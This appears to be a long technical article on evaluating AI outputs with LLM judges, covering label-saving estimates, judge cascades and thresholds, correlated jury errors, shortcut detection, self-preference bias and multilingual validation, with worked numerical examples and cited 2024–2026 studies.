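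However, even the overall results could differ a lot. The small jury gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.3% on the whole benchmark, and the large jury gave it 49.6%. The juries differed by at most half a point on each of GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Both juries ranked the four agents in the same order, but Gemini's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 15.5 points to 5.9.

Looram and colleagues collected no human labels, so it is unclear how much accuracy the large jury adds for its extra cost. When two juries disagree on a pass-or-fail decision, exactly one is right. If the large jury is right in every disagreement, it avoids 16 mistakes per 100 criteria, at about 38 cents per mistake avoided. If it is right in three quarters of them, it avoids a net 8 mistakes per 100, at about 76 cents each. If it is right in half, it adds nothing. The study contains roughly 70 disagreements, and experts could have labeled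 only those to produce a useful estimate for little money.

### Buying human labels instead

If the company acts on individual verdicts, human labels on a sample won't correct the verdicts on replies outside it, so only a better judge will help. If it wants an overall score, it can combine a few human labels with many verdicts, so it can spend its money on either more labels or a better judge.

Kim sets this up as a study in two stages. The judge rates all N items, and people rate a random sample of n. The estimate starts from the judge's average and corrects it by the average gap between people and the judge on the sample. Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 new replies. On 200 labelled ones, it passes 75% and the annotators pass 70%, so the corrected estimate is 73%. This needs fresh human labels for each new evaluation, but it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates have stayed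 the same. (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate.)

How many labels this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If a study without a judge would need n* human ratings, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number needed with one:

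n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²))

With n* = 200 and R² = 0.70, 2,000 judge ratings reduce the number of human ratings needed to 65. Rating more items with the same judge can't reduce it below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. Additional judge ratings therefore soon save few human ratings, and larger savings require a judge with a higher R².

This makes it possible to price a larger judge in human labels. Here are two invented judges, each rating 2,000 replies, with human labels at $1:

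| | R² | Price per verdict | Human labels needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | – | 200 | $200 |
| Small judge | 0.5 | $0.004 | 106 | $114 |
| Large judge | 0.7 | $0.013 | 65 | $91 |

The large judge saves 41 labels, so it is the better buy if it costs at most about 2 cents more per verdict. If an expert charges $20 per label, the limit rises to 41 cents, and almost any larger judge with this R² would be worth its price.

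For yes-or-no verdicts, R² is the square of phi. The refund judge that agreed with people on 81% of replies had a phi of 0.53, so its R² is 0.28 and it could replace at most 28% of the labels.

A team has to estimate R² in a pilot, and if it overestimates R², it will collect too few labels. If the company plans for 0.7 and collects 65 labels, but the true value is 0.5, its estimate will be only as precise as one from about 126 labels.

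When a judge predicts human ratings well on some items and poorly on others, people should rate more of the poorly predicted items. Kim gives an example with 500 items in each group, R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and a target precision equal to that of 200 human ratings without the judge. The best division uses 33 human ratings from the well-predicted group and 61 from the other, or 94 in total. By the same formula, an even split would take about 101. Rating mostly well-predicted items would take many more, since 150 ratings from that group and 45 from the other, or 195 in total, give about the same precision.

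### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the system it evaluates can at most double the value of the human labels. With 200 labels, the estimate would be no more precise than one from 400 labels without a judge, however many items the judge grades.

They first show that the value of the labels can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Then they show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under these conditions:

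- The true scores and the judge's scores are both yes or no.
- The labelled items are a uniform random sample, and the method gives an unbiased estimate.
- The judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds.

Roughly, this is because the company has to measure the judge's mistakes to correct for them. If the judge is wrong as often as the system is, measuring them takes nearly as many labels as measuring the system directly.

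Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts 80 of those but rejects the other 10, along with all 10 wrong answers. The judge agrees with the true scores on 90% of answers, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. Suppose another judge ignores the answers and accepts 90% of them at random. It agrees with the true scores on 82% of answers and its average score is correct, but ρ is zero and it saves no labels. As Dorner and colleagues point out, high agreement does not guarantee a saving.

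A more accurate judge raises the maximum factor, to 4 if it makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates. The refund judge is already too accurate for the original limit to apply, because it agrees with people on 81% of replies and the assistant succeeds on only 70%. But its ρ² is 0.28, so its factor is still only about 1.4.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no scores, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often well below 2. The factor improved somewhat when they used the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 when the judge evaluated the stronger Claude 3.5.

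Skipping the correction saves labels but is risky when systems are close. Without further assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement is only guaranteed to rank two systems correctly if they are at least 30 points apart, because its bias could be 15 points in either direction. That is the worst case, and the judges in earlier sections often ranked much closer systems correctly. But Dorner and colleagues describe a plausible way for a ranking to go wrong. Suppose several systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers as mistakes, so it ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order.

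The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Sampling by group can also help, though in the paper's tests it rarely reduced the number of true labels needed by more than a factor of 2 for the strongest systems. The theorem covers any cheap substitute for true labels, so it also limits what a team can save by using crowd workers who are less accurate than the system they grade.

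## Sending only some items to the expensive judge

A team can use two judges together instead of choosing between them. In a cascade, a cheap judge grades every item and passes only its uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge or a person:

1. The cheap judge returns a verdict and a confidence value, ideally the probability that the verdict is right.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, which the team has set on held-out labels, the verdict stands.
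3. Otherwise the expensive judge grades the item without seeing the cheap verdict, and the expensive verdict counts.

Suppose a cheap verdict costs $0.001, an expensive one costs $0.03, and the cheap judge sends 25% of items to the expensive judge. The average cost per item is 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.03 = $0.0085, or 28% of the cost of using the expensive judge alone. Because every item needs a cheap verdict first, the saving disappears if the cheap judge sends on about 97% of items.

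A cascade is more accurate than the cheap judge only because of escalated items that the cheap judge gets wrong and the expensive one gets right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 replies:

| | Kept by the cheap judge | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges right | 715 | 135 |
| Only the cheap judge right | 15 | 15 |
| Only the expensive judge right | 10 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 |

The cheap judge alone gets 880 replies right. Escalation corrects 70 of its mistakes but makes 15 of its correct verdicts wrong, which brings the cascade to 935. The expensive judge alone gets 930, slightly fewer than the cascade, because the cascade keeps 15 replies that only the cheap judge gets right and loses 10 that only the expensive judge gets right. No threshold can fix the 40 replies that both judges get wrong.

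The team should therefore choose the second judge by its accuracy on the escalated items (here 205 of 250 correct), not by its overall accuracy. It should also compare the cascade with a baseline that escalates a random 25% of replies, which would get about 893 right at the same cost.

If the confidence values are true probabilities, the team can derive the threshold from costs. Escalating an item is worthwhile when:

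cheap judge's confidence < chance that the expensive judge is right − price of an expensive verdict / cost of a mistake

If the expensive judge is right on 90% of borderline replies and a mistake costs $1, the company should escalate any verdict with confidence below 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87.

### A guaranteed rate of agreement

Confidence values are often far from true probabilities. When Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo how confident it was in its preferences between chatbot answers, its stated confidence differed from the actual rate of human agreement by about 22 percentage points on average. Their paper, *Trust or Escalate*, presents a way to set the threshold that works even when the confidence values are badly scaled.

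The team picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. It has people label a calibration set, then tries thresholds from the strictest down. At each one it counts the accepted verdicts that disagree with the human label, and computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement from the binomial distribution. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds 10% and uses the one before. With 500 invented calibration items:

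| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 380 | 34 | 8.9% | 11.1% |

The team would use 0.80. If it had looked only at the observed rate, it would have chosen 0.70 and run a much larger risk of missing the target. Jung and colleagues tested both approaches on human votes about summaries, using 1,000 random splits of the data and a 90% target. Setting GPT-4 Turbo's threshold by the observed rate met the target in 47.5% of splits, while their cascade, which uses the bound, met it in 90.8%.

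The bound is hard to meet when a threshold accepts few items. With 50 accepted items and the same target, it allows only one disagreement. With fewer than 22, it can't be met even with no disagreements, so the strictest threshold tried must accept at least 22.

The cascade used Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own confidence threshold. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence also fell below its threshold, the item got no verdict. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of pairs, the cascade met a target of 80% agreement while grading 79% of the pairs. For a target of 90%, it graded only 48%. People disagreed more on the ungraded pairs, so the graded pairs aren't a fair sample for estimating a system's overall score.

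To get better confidence values, the researchers prompted each judge up to five times, each time with a few preferences from a different annotator as examples, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut the average error in confidence from 22 points to 9.5. Examples with random labels cut it to 11.3, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating real annotators.

Repeated prompting also eliminates the saving. In *Trust or Escalate*, a cascade with five prompts per judge cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4 and graded 61% of the pairs, compared with 63% with five prompts. All these models are old, but the method for setting the threshold works with any judge.

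The guarantee has several conditions:

- Future items must come from the same distribution as the calibration set. When the researchers calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, the cascade still met its targets in at least 90% of splits, but the questions and voters came from the same site, so this was a fairly mild change.
- Higher confidence should mean less disagreement. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that this may not hold in practice. If it doesn't, the search can stop early and leave many items ungraded.
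- The promised rate is an average over the accepted items. Agreement could be 95% on easy replies and 70% on hard ones.
- The guarantee concerns agreement with the human label, including any mistakes in it.

### Decision models as the cheap judge

Decision models are a newer kind of cheap judge that return confidence values directly. Given a question and a list of permitted answers, they give a probability for each answer without writing any text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested two of them in autumn 2026, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three lower-priced language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test used 5,003 answer-criterion pairs, in nine panels drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels.

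The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev graded all nine panels for about six cents. With three language models and nine panels, there were 27 comparisons of accuracy for each decision model:

| | Decision model ahead | Decision model behind | Within 5 points | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Decider | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

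The first two columns count statistically significant differences. The results are good evidence that a decision model can often replace a cheap language model, but not that the two are equally accurate. Many comparisons were inconclusive, and the researchers chose the five-point margin after seeing the data. All four of Jev's deficits were on panels with graded scores.

A cascade needs models that make different mistakes, but the three language models repeated most of the decision models' confident errors, even though decision models work so differently. Jev, the cheap classifier from the last section, was tested on its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded panels. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these 84 errors. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50.3%, judging by how often each model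 gave the same wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Some of these shared errors may be problems with the labels. On the panels with several raters, the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven graded panels, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. In either case, a cascade can't bring its answers on these items into line with the human labels, because its second judge gives the same answer as its first.

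Rao and Callison-Burch then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades in which a decision model judged first. With the lower-priced language models as second judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the threshold on the same pairs they scored. In the main runs, they chose the threshold on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The largest gain for a Jev cascade was then 1.5 points, and on six of the nine panels the cascade was worse than the best single judge.

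The savings were much larger. On seven of the nine panels, a Jev cascade matched the best language model for less than half its price. The Decider's cascades gained little accuracy partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six panels.

### Why another study of Jev found a gain

*JEV-as-a-Judge*, from September 2026, reports a cascade that was more accurate than the expensive judge behind it. The researchers had Jev choose the better of two answers in both orders, averaged its probabilities, and escalated pairs with a confidence below 0.9 to GPT-6 Astra. They had set this threshold on 96 other pairs. They later ran a live test on new collections of pairs, with stricter thresholds:

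| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 75% |

The cascade's 0.9-point gain over GPT-6 comes entirely from RewardBench, where Jev was already as good as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, the cascade was slightly worse than GPT-6, though the difference could be due to chance.

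Most of the apparent conflict with Rao and Callison-Burch comes from the choice of baseline. They compared each cascade with the best single judge, while *JEV-as-a-Judge* used GPT-6 as the baseline, which was less accurate overall than the cheaper GPT-5.6. On a larger set of 4,850 items, GPT-5.6 alone was right on 91.1% and a cascade from Jev to GPT-5.6 on 91.2%, so the cascade was practically no more accurate than the best single judge but cost about a third as much.

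The tasks also differed. JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, and GPT-6, which is far better at the task than Jev, corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. The second judges in the rubric study were often no more accurate than Jev, and they graded criteria that people disagree on. Both studies support using Jev to save money, but neither shows a reliable gain in accuracy over the best available judge.

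How much a cascade saves depends on the task. Jev came within about three points of GPT-6 when the text contained what was needed for the verdict, such as when checking whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles, which require a judge to reason through the problem. Most of its errors on these tasks had low confidence, so the cascade caught them, but only by escalating most of the pairs to the expensive judge.

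Elaborate wrong answers were more dangerous because they misled Jev without lowering its confidence. Among verdicts Jev gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On long answers with no reference text to check against, Jev's confidence was useless for finding its errors. A stronger second judge might not have helped, since GPT-5.4 was right on only 56% of these and was even more confident on average.

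### How many labels the threshold needs

Choosing the threshold requires its own set of labelled items, and a threshold that works on one task may fail on another. When GPT-5.6 was the second judge, tuning on the 96 pairs gave a threshold of 0.7. This worked on RewardBench, but on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs, it made the cascade 4.8 points worse than GPT-5.6 alone.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* compares two rules for choosing a threshold when the team is willing to lose two points of accuracy. One accepts the most lenient threshold whose observed loss is at most two points. The other requires the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within two points:

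d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Each item scores +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the expensive judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these scores is d, their standard deviation is s, and n is the number of items. If the cascade loses 2 of 100 items and gains none, d is −0.02, which satisfies the simple rule. But s is 0.14, so the lower end of the confidence interval for d is −0.043, and the threshold fails the stricter rule.

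In simulations, the simple rule lost more than two points on new pairs in 40% to 50% of trials, however many labels it had. The stricter rule did so in about 5% of trials with 96 labels, and in under 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold. In the live test, the stricter rule gave a threshold of 0.95 for one collection and 0.99 for the other, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy on both. The refund company could follow this procedure with about 100 replies that it hasn't used to choose either judge. If it has several quite different kinds of reply, it should set a threshold for each.

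### Deciding before either judge runs

A cascade runs the cheap judge on every item, even those that obviously need the expensive one. A router avoids this by choosing a judge based on the item before either judge runs. *Reasoning Is Not Free*, from May 2026, applies the idea to a single model that can either answer immediately or reason first.

The researchers compared the two modes in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning improved accuracy most on maths and code, where the judge must check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the judge worse by leading it to consider irrelevant points. The possible gain from choosing the right mode for each item was smaller for larger models, so a frontier judge may benefit less.

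Their router, RACER, is a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers as input. To train it, the researchers ran both modes on about 40,000 labelled pairs and recorded whether each mode was right and how many tokens it used. The training maximizes the number of correct verdicts while keeping average token use within a set limit.

A budget that holds on the training data can fail on new data. In one collection, reasoning used 3.4 times as many tokens as answering at once, and in another 11.2 times. RACER prepares for this by training as if the data were worse than they are. It gives extra weight to pairs that the chosen mode got wrong when it estimates accuracy, and to expensive pairs when it estimates cost. The accuracy weight is proportional to:

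e^((average score − pair's score) / τ)

The score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A smaller τ makes training more pessimistic, and with τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one. In a test where new items were more expensive than the training items, weighting only the costs kept the router within its budget but reduced its accuracy somewhat.

On data similar to its training data, RACER did as well as always reasoning at about half the cost. On three other benchmarks, with a budget of four times the cost of answering without reasoning, it was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three other routers. It used the same number of tokens for one model size and up to 15% more for the others, so the advantage is modest. A router also needs thousands of labelled pairs and can't use the cheap judge's confidence in its answer. For a team with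 a few hundred labels, a cascade is much easier to set up.

### Why a jury can hold fewer votes than members

A team can also have several judges grade every item and combine their verdicts, instead of escalating only the uncertain items. AsymmetryZero's small jury was far cheaper than its large one, but with a jury of any size, the team still pays for every judge on every item. Combining verdicts can correct one judge's mistakes if the others don't make the same ones.

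If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges are worth about this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine frontier models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had labels from 100 people. The nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

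Human reviewers' errors are correlated too, but less than language models' errors. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight language models review 1,404 conference papers. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. None of six remedies, including more diverse models, both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

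Adding members may not help at all. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a vote can keep making the same mistakes however large the jury is. Suppose half of the items are true yeses, and on each of these the jury swings together, to yes 80% of the time and to no 20% of the time. Each member is better than chance, but the majority gets 10% of all items wrong, whether the jury has ten members or a thousand. According to *CARE*, a shared preference for long answers is one possible cause of such swings, and averaging can amplify the mistake.

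Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, from August 2026, explains how to discount judges that tend to agree. The method estimates how reliable each judge is and how strongly each pair of judges moves together. It needs no human labels for this:

1. Start with a guess at how reliable the judges are, and use it to estimate the probability that each item's true label is yes.
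2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each judge's reliability and the links between judges.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.

In the simpler version, the result is a weighted vote in which similar judges count for less. A more flexible version lets the links differ between true yeses and true noes, so that the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the label. These are the best results with ten judges:

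| Task | Equal votes | Votes weighted by reliability | Adjusted for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is the summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Amazon reports a relative improvement of 9% to 14% over weighted votes, which is 7 to 10 percentage points. That is still large, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge, so it doesn't show that the company needs ten judges. The omission matters because Rao and Callison-Burch found no case in which a jury's median verdict was significantly more accurate than its best member.

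*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found that established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an ideal one with independent errors, even with access to the correct answers. This is much less encouraging than Amazon's result, but the tasks and judges differ, and Amazon's method may be better than the established ones. Even so, no method that uses only verdicts can detect a mistake that every judge makes every time, because it looks exactly like a correct answer.

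A team with human labels can measure how often two judges make the same mistakes before it pays for a second judge or a jury. Suppose two judges each get 40 of 200 yes-or-no items wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 200 = 8 items. If both are wrong on 30, the second judge can correct at most 10 of the first one's 40 mistakes. The team should make this comparison separately for easy and hard items, because even unrelated judges tend to fail on the same hard ones.

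## When a judge agrees for the wrong reasons, and when to test again

A judge can match human labels by relying on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. Suppose 70 of the refund company's 100 labelled replies state the refund deadline, and a judge passes any reply that mentions a number of days. It passes 68 of the 70, plus 3 others that say how long a payment takes, so it agrees with people on 95% of replies. Next month, the company's assistant starts ending every reply with "your money will arrive within 5 days". The judge now passes every reply, so if 70% still state the deadline, its agreement drops to 70%. Labelling more replies from the first month would not have revealed the problem, because checking for a number of days worked well that month.

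A team can estimate how much agreement shortcuts could produce on its validation set by training a simple program that can't do the task. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did this for several public datasets, with programs that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On pairs from MT-Bench, they matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes 80% agreement on MT-Bench less impressive, though it doesn't prove that judges use surface features, and people may simply prefer longer answers.

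Trying to remove a shortcut from a dataset can leave the opposite shortcut in its place. RewardBench was designed so that judges would not gain by preferring long answers, but a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of its pairs. On RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of both answers, the surface programs were right on only 54.7% of pairs.

Length is the most studied shortcut, and results differ. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did when the answers were within 25% of each other in length. When one answer was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The longer answers also differed in content, so the judges may have been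 responding to that instead. Norman and colleagues tested 21 mostly newer judges and found almost no length bias in any of them. A team can repeat *PRIMEAPE*'s comparison on its own data by grouping answer pairs by length ratio.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct check is to edit an item and see whether the verdict changes. It should change when the team alters only the property that should matter, and stay the same when the team alters only something that should not. The refund company could delete the deadline from 50 replies and keep everything else, including the sentence about the 5 days. The judge with the shortcut would still pass nearly all of them.

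Both edits are necessary because a bad judge can do well on one of them. A program that passes every reply never changes its verdict after an irrelevant edit, and a judge that answers at random often changes its verdict after a relevant one. Together, the edits test construct validity, or whether the judge measures what it is supposed to.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026) used this design with seven judges in four domains. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Meaningful edits made the claim go further, for instance by changing "some" to "all" or deleting "may". Surface edits changed only the formatting, word order or formality of the sentence. Three annotators checked the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept 246 of the 288 meaningful edits and 96 of the 190 surface edits.

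The study's two measures are invariance, the share of surface edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers compared them at thresholds where each judge's invariance was at least 90%. These are the results for four of the judges and the average of all seven:

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when asked again |
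|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 97% |
| Average of seven | 94.5% | 31.9% | – |

On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed them. All seven were worse at detecting when a claim had become more confident (26.2% on average) than when it had been broadened to cover more cases (38.3%). Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed only 21% of verdicts.

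The high invariance partly results from how the researchers set the thresholds, so the low sensitivity is the more informative finding. A judge may also have lowered its score after an edit, but not by enough to cross the threshold. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the edits were subtle. The invariance figure doesn't cover length, because the annotators couldn't agree whether the lengthened sentences still made the same claim.

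The company needs annotators for subtle edits, since the annotators in this study rejected 42 of the edits that were supposed to change a claim's meaning. It hardly needs them for an obvious edit, such as deleting a deadline.

### Repeating a verdict doesn't make it right

The last column of the table shows that repeatability is a poor guide to sensitivity. Haiku repeated its grades least often of the seven judges but was the most sensitive, while Llama 4 Scout was very repeatable but missed almost everything.

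Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared repeatability with human agreement directly. GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions, and nine annotators scored each response from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967, which is unusually high for independent scores on such a wide scale. Two small judges running on a local computer then scored every response three times:

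| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score minus the human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was more repeatable but less accurate than the other judge. On maths questions, the correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.03. The two judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human scores. Controlling for length hardly changed the correlations, so length wasn't the cause.

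Both judges are old and weak, and all the responses came from one poor model, so we can infer little about current judges from the size of the gap. But consistency is different from accuracy for any judge, because a low temperature makes a model repeat itself whether or not it is right. Running a judge several times on the same responses helps measure its noise, but measuring its accuracy still requires human labels.

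Reading a judge's explanations doesn't settle the question either, because a judge can argue coherently for a wrong verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' explanations without the answers being judged. When the verdict contradicted the human label, people could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations, and only 2% of them pointed to the human label.

Comparing the judge's reasons with people's reasons is more informative. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, did this at Netflix for short texts that explain why the service recommends a title. Human raters wrote down why they rejected a text, and a second model checked whether the judge had rejected it for the same reason. The second model agreed with trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs. The reasons matter at Netflix because another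 model uses them to rewrite the rejected text.

### Favouritism towards related models

A judge may favour answers from its own model or from models by the same company, and overall agreement can hide this completely. Suppose the refund company tests two assistants on 100 labelled replies each, and the judge comes from the same company as assistant X:

| | Passed by annotators | Passed by judge | False positives | False negatives | Agreement | Signed error |
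|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X | 70 | 76 | 8 | 2 | 90% | +6 |
| Assistant Y | 70 | 64 | 2 | 8 | 90% | −6 |

The signed error is the judge's pass rate minus the annotators'. Overall, the judge agrees with the annotators on 90% of replies and matches their average pass rate exactly, but it puts assistant X 12 points ahead of an equally good assistant. The 95% interval for this false lead is about 3 to 21 points, so 100 replies per assistant are enough to detect it.

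A difference in signed error doesn't prove favouritism, because X's mistakes might be harder to spot. To find out, the company can have an unrelated judge score the same replies. If that judge also overrates X, the cause is probably the replies rather than favouritism.

Comparing a judge's scores for models from its own family with its scores for other models is a misleading test of favouritism, because its family's answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers, though no model judged its own. By this comparison, the Qwen judge appeared to favour its family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, but these figures mostly reflected the quality of the answers (a correlation of 0.95).

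The researchers then kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers had the same lift, winning 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Across all four families, the lift ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it was just as strong when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text from a judge's own family was easier for the judge to predict.

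Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same idea with newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure of favouritism is:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Removing the grading criteria didn't reduce it, and showing the models' names reduced it only slightly.

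Measuring bias by how often a judge preferred its own answer would have given different results from comparing its rankings with those of the other judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also put Opus first overall. They placed its answers second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places could hardly have been larger. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30% of comparisons, yet it ranked that answer 0.73 places higher than the others did. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a model's ranking of its own answers or the other judges' ranking was closer to expert opinion.

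Only some judges favour related models. In PRIMEAPE, judges favoured a related model by 5 to 11 points more than people and unrelated judges did in nine of twelve pairings, but Llama 3.3 70B was slightly harsher on its own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no favouritism in any of three model families after subtracting the human scores and the effect that unrelated judges shared. A team should therefore test its own judge for favouritism, or choose one unrelated to the systems it evaluates.

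### Validation in other languages

A judge validated in English may be much worse in another language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges in multilingual settings or in languages with little training data. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two papers checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight didn't check it at all. Three of those eight used the judge in languages with little training data, including Nepali and Yoruba.

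The review concludes that researchers often skip validation for low-resource languages. The headline figures probably understate the problem, because a paper counts among the 23 even if it validated the judge only in English. One team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with people only in English. The papers were published by November 2025, so most of the judges are old.

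A judge's reliability is likely to differ between languages. The review cites Fu and Liu, who found that judges' verdicts were inconsistent across 25 languages (a kappa of about 0.3), especially in low-resource ones. In PRIMEAPE, three judges matched the human label on only 6% of Yoruba pairs when assessing safety, because they almost always chose a winner, while people mostly saw no difference. If the refund company starts answering customers in Yoruba, it needs labels from Yoruba speakers and should report the Yoruba results separately.

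### When the annotators are wrong

All these tests treat human labels as correct, so a judge can lose points for being right when the annotators lack the relevant knowledge. Other disagreements come from different readings of the rules. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, two such differences explain 66 of the 102 disagreements between the judge and the annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, and the researchers think the model applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

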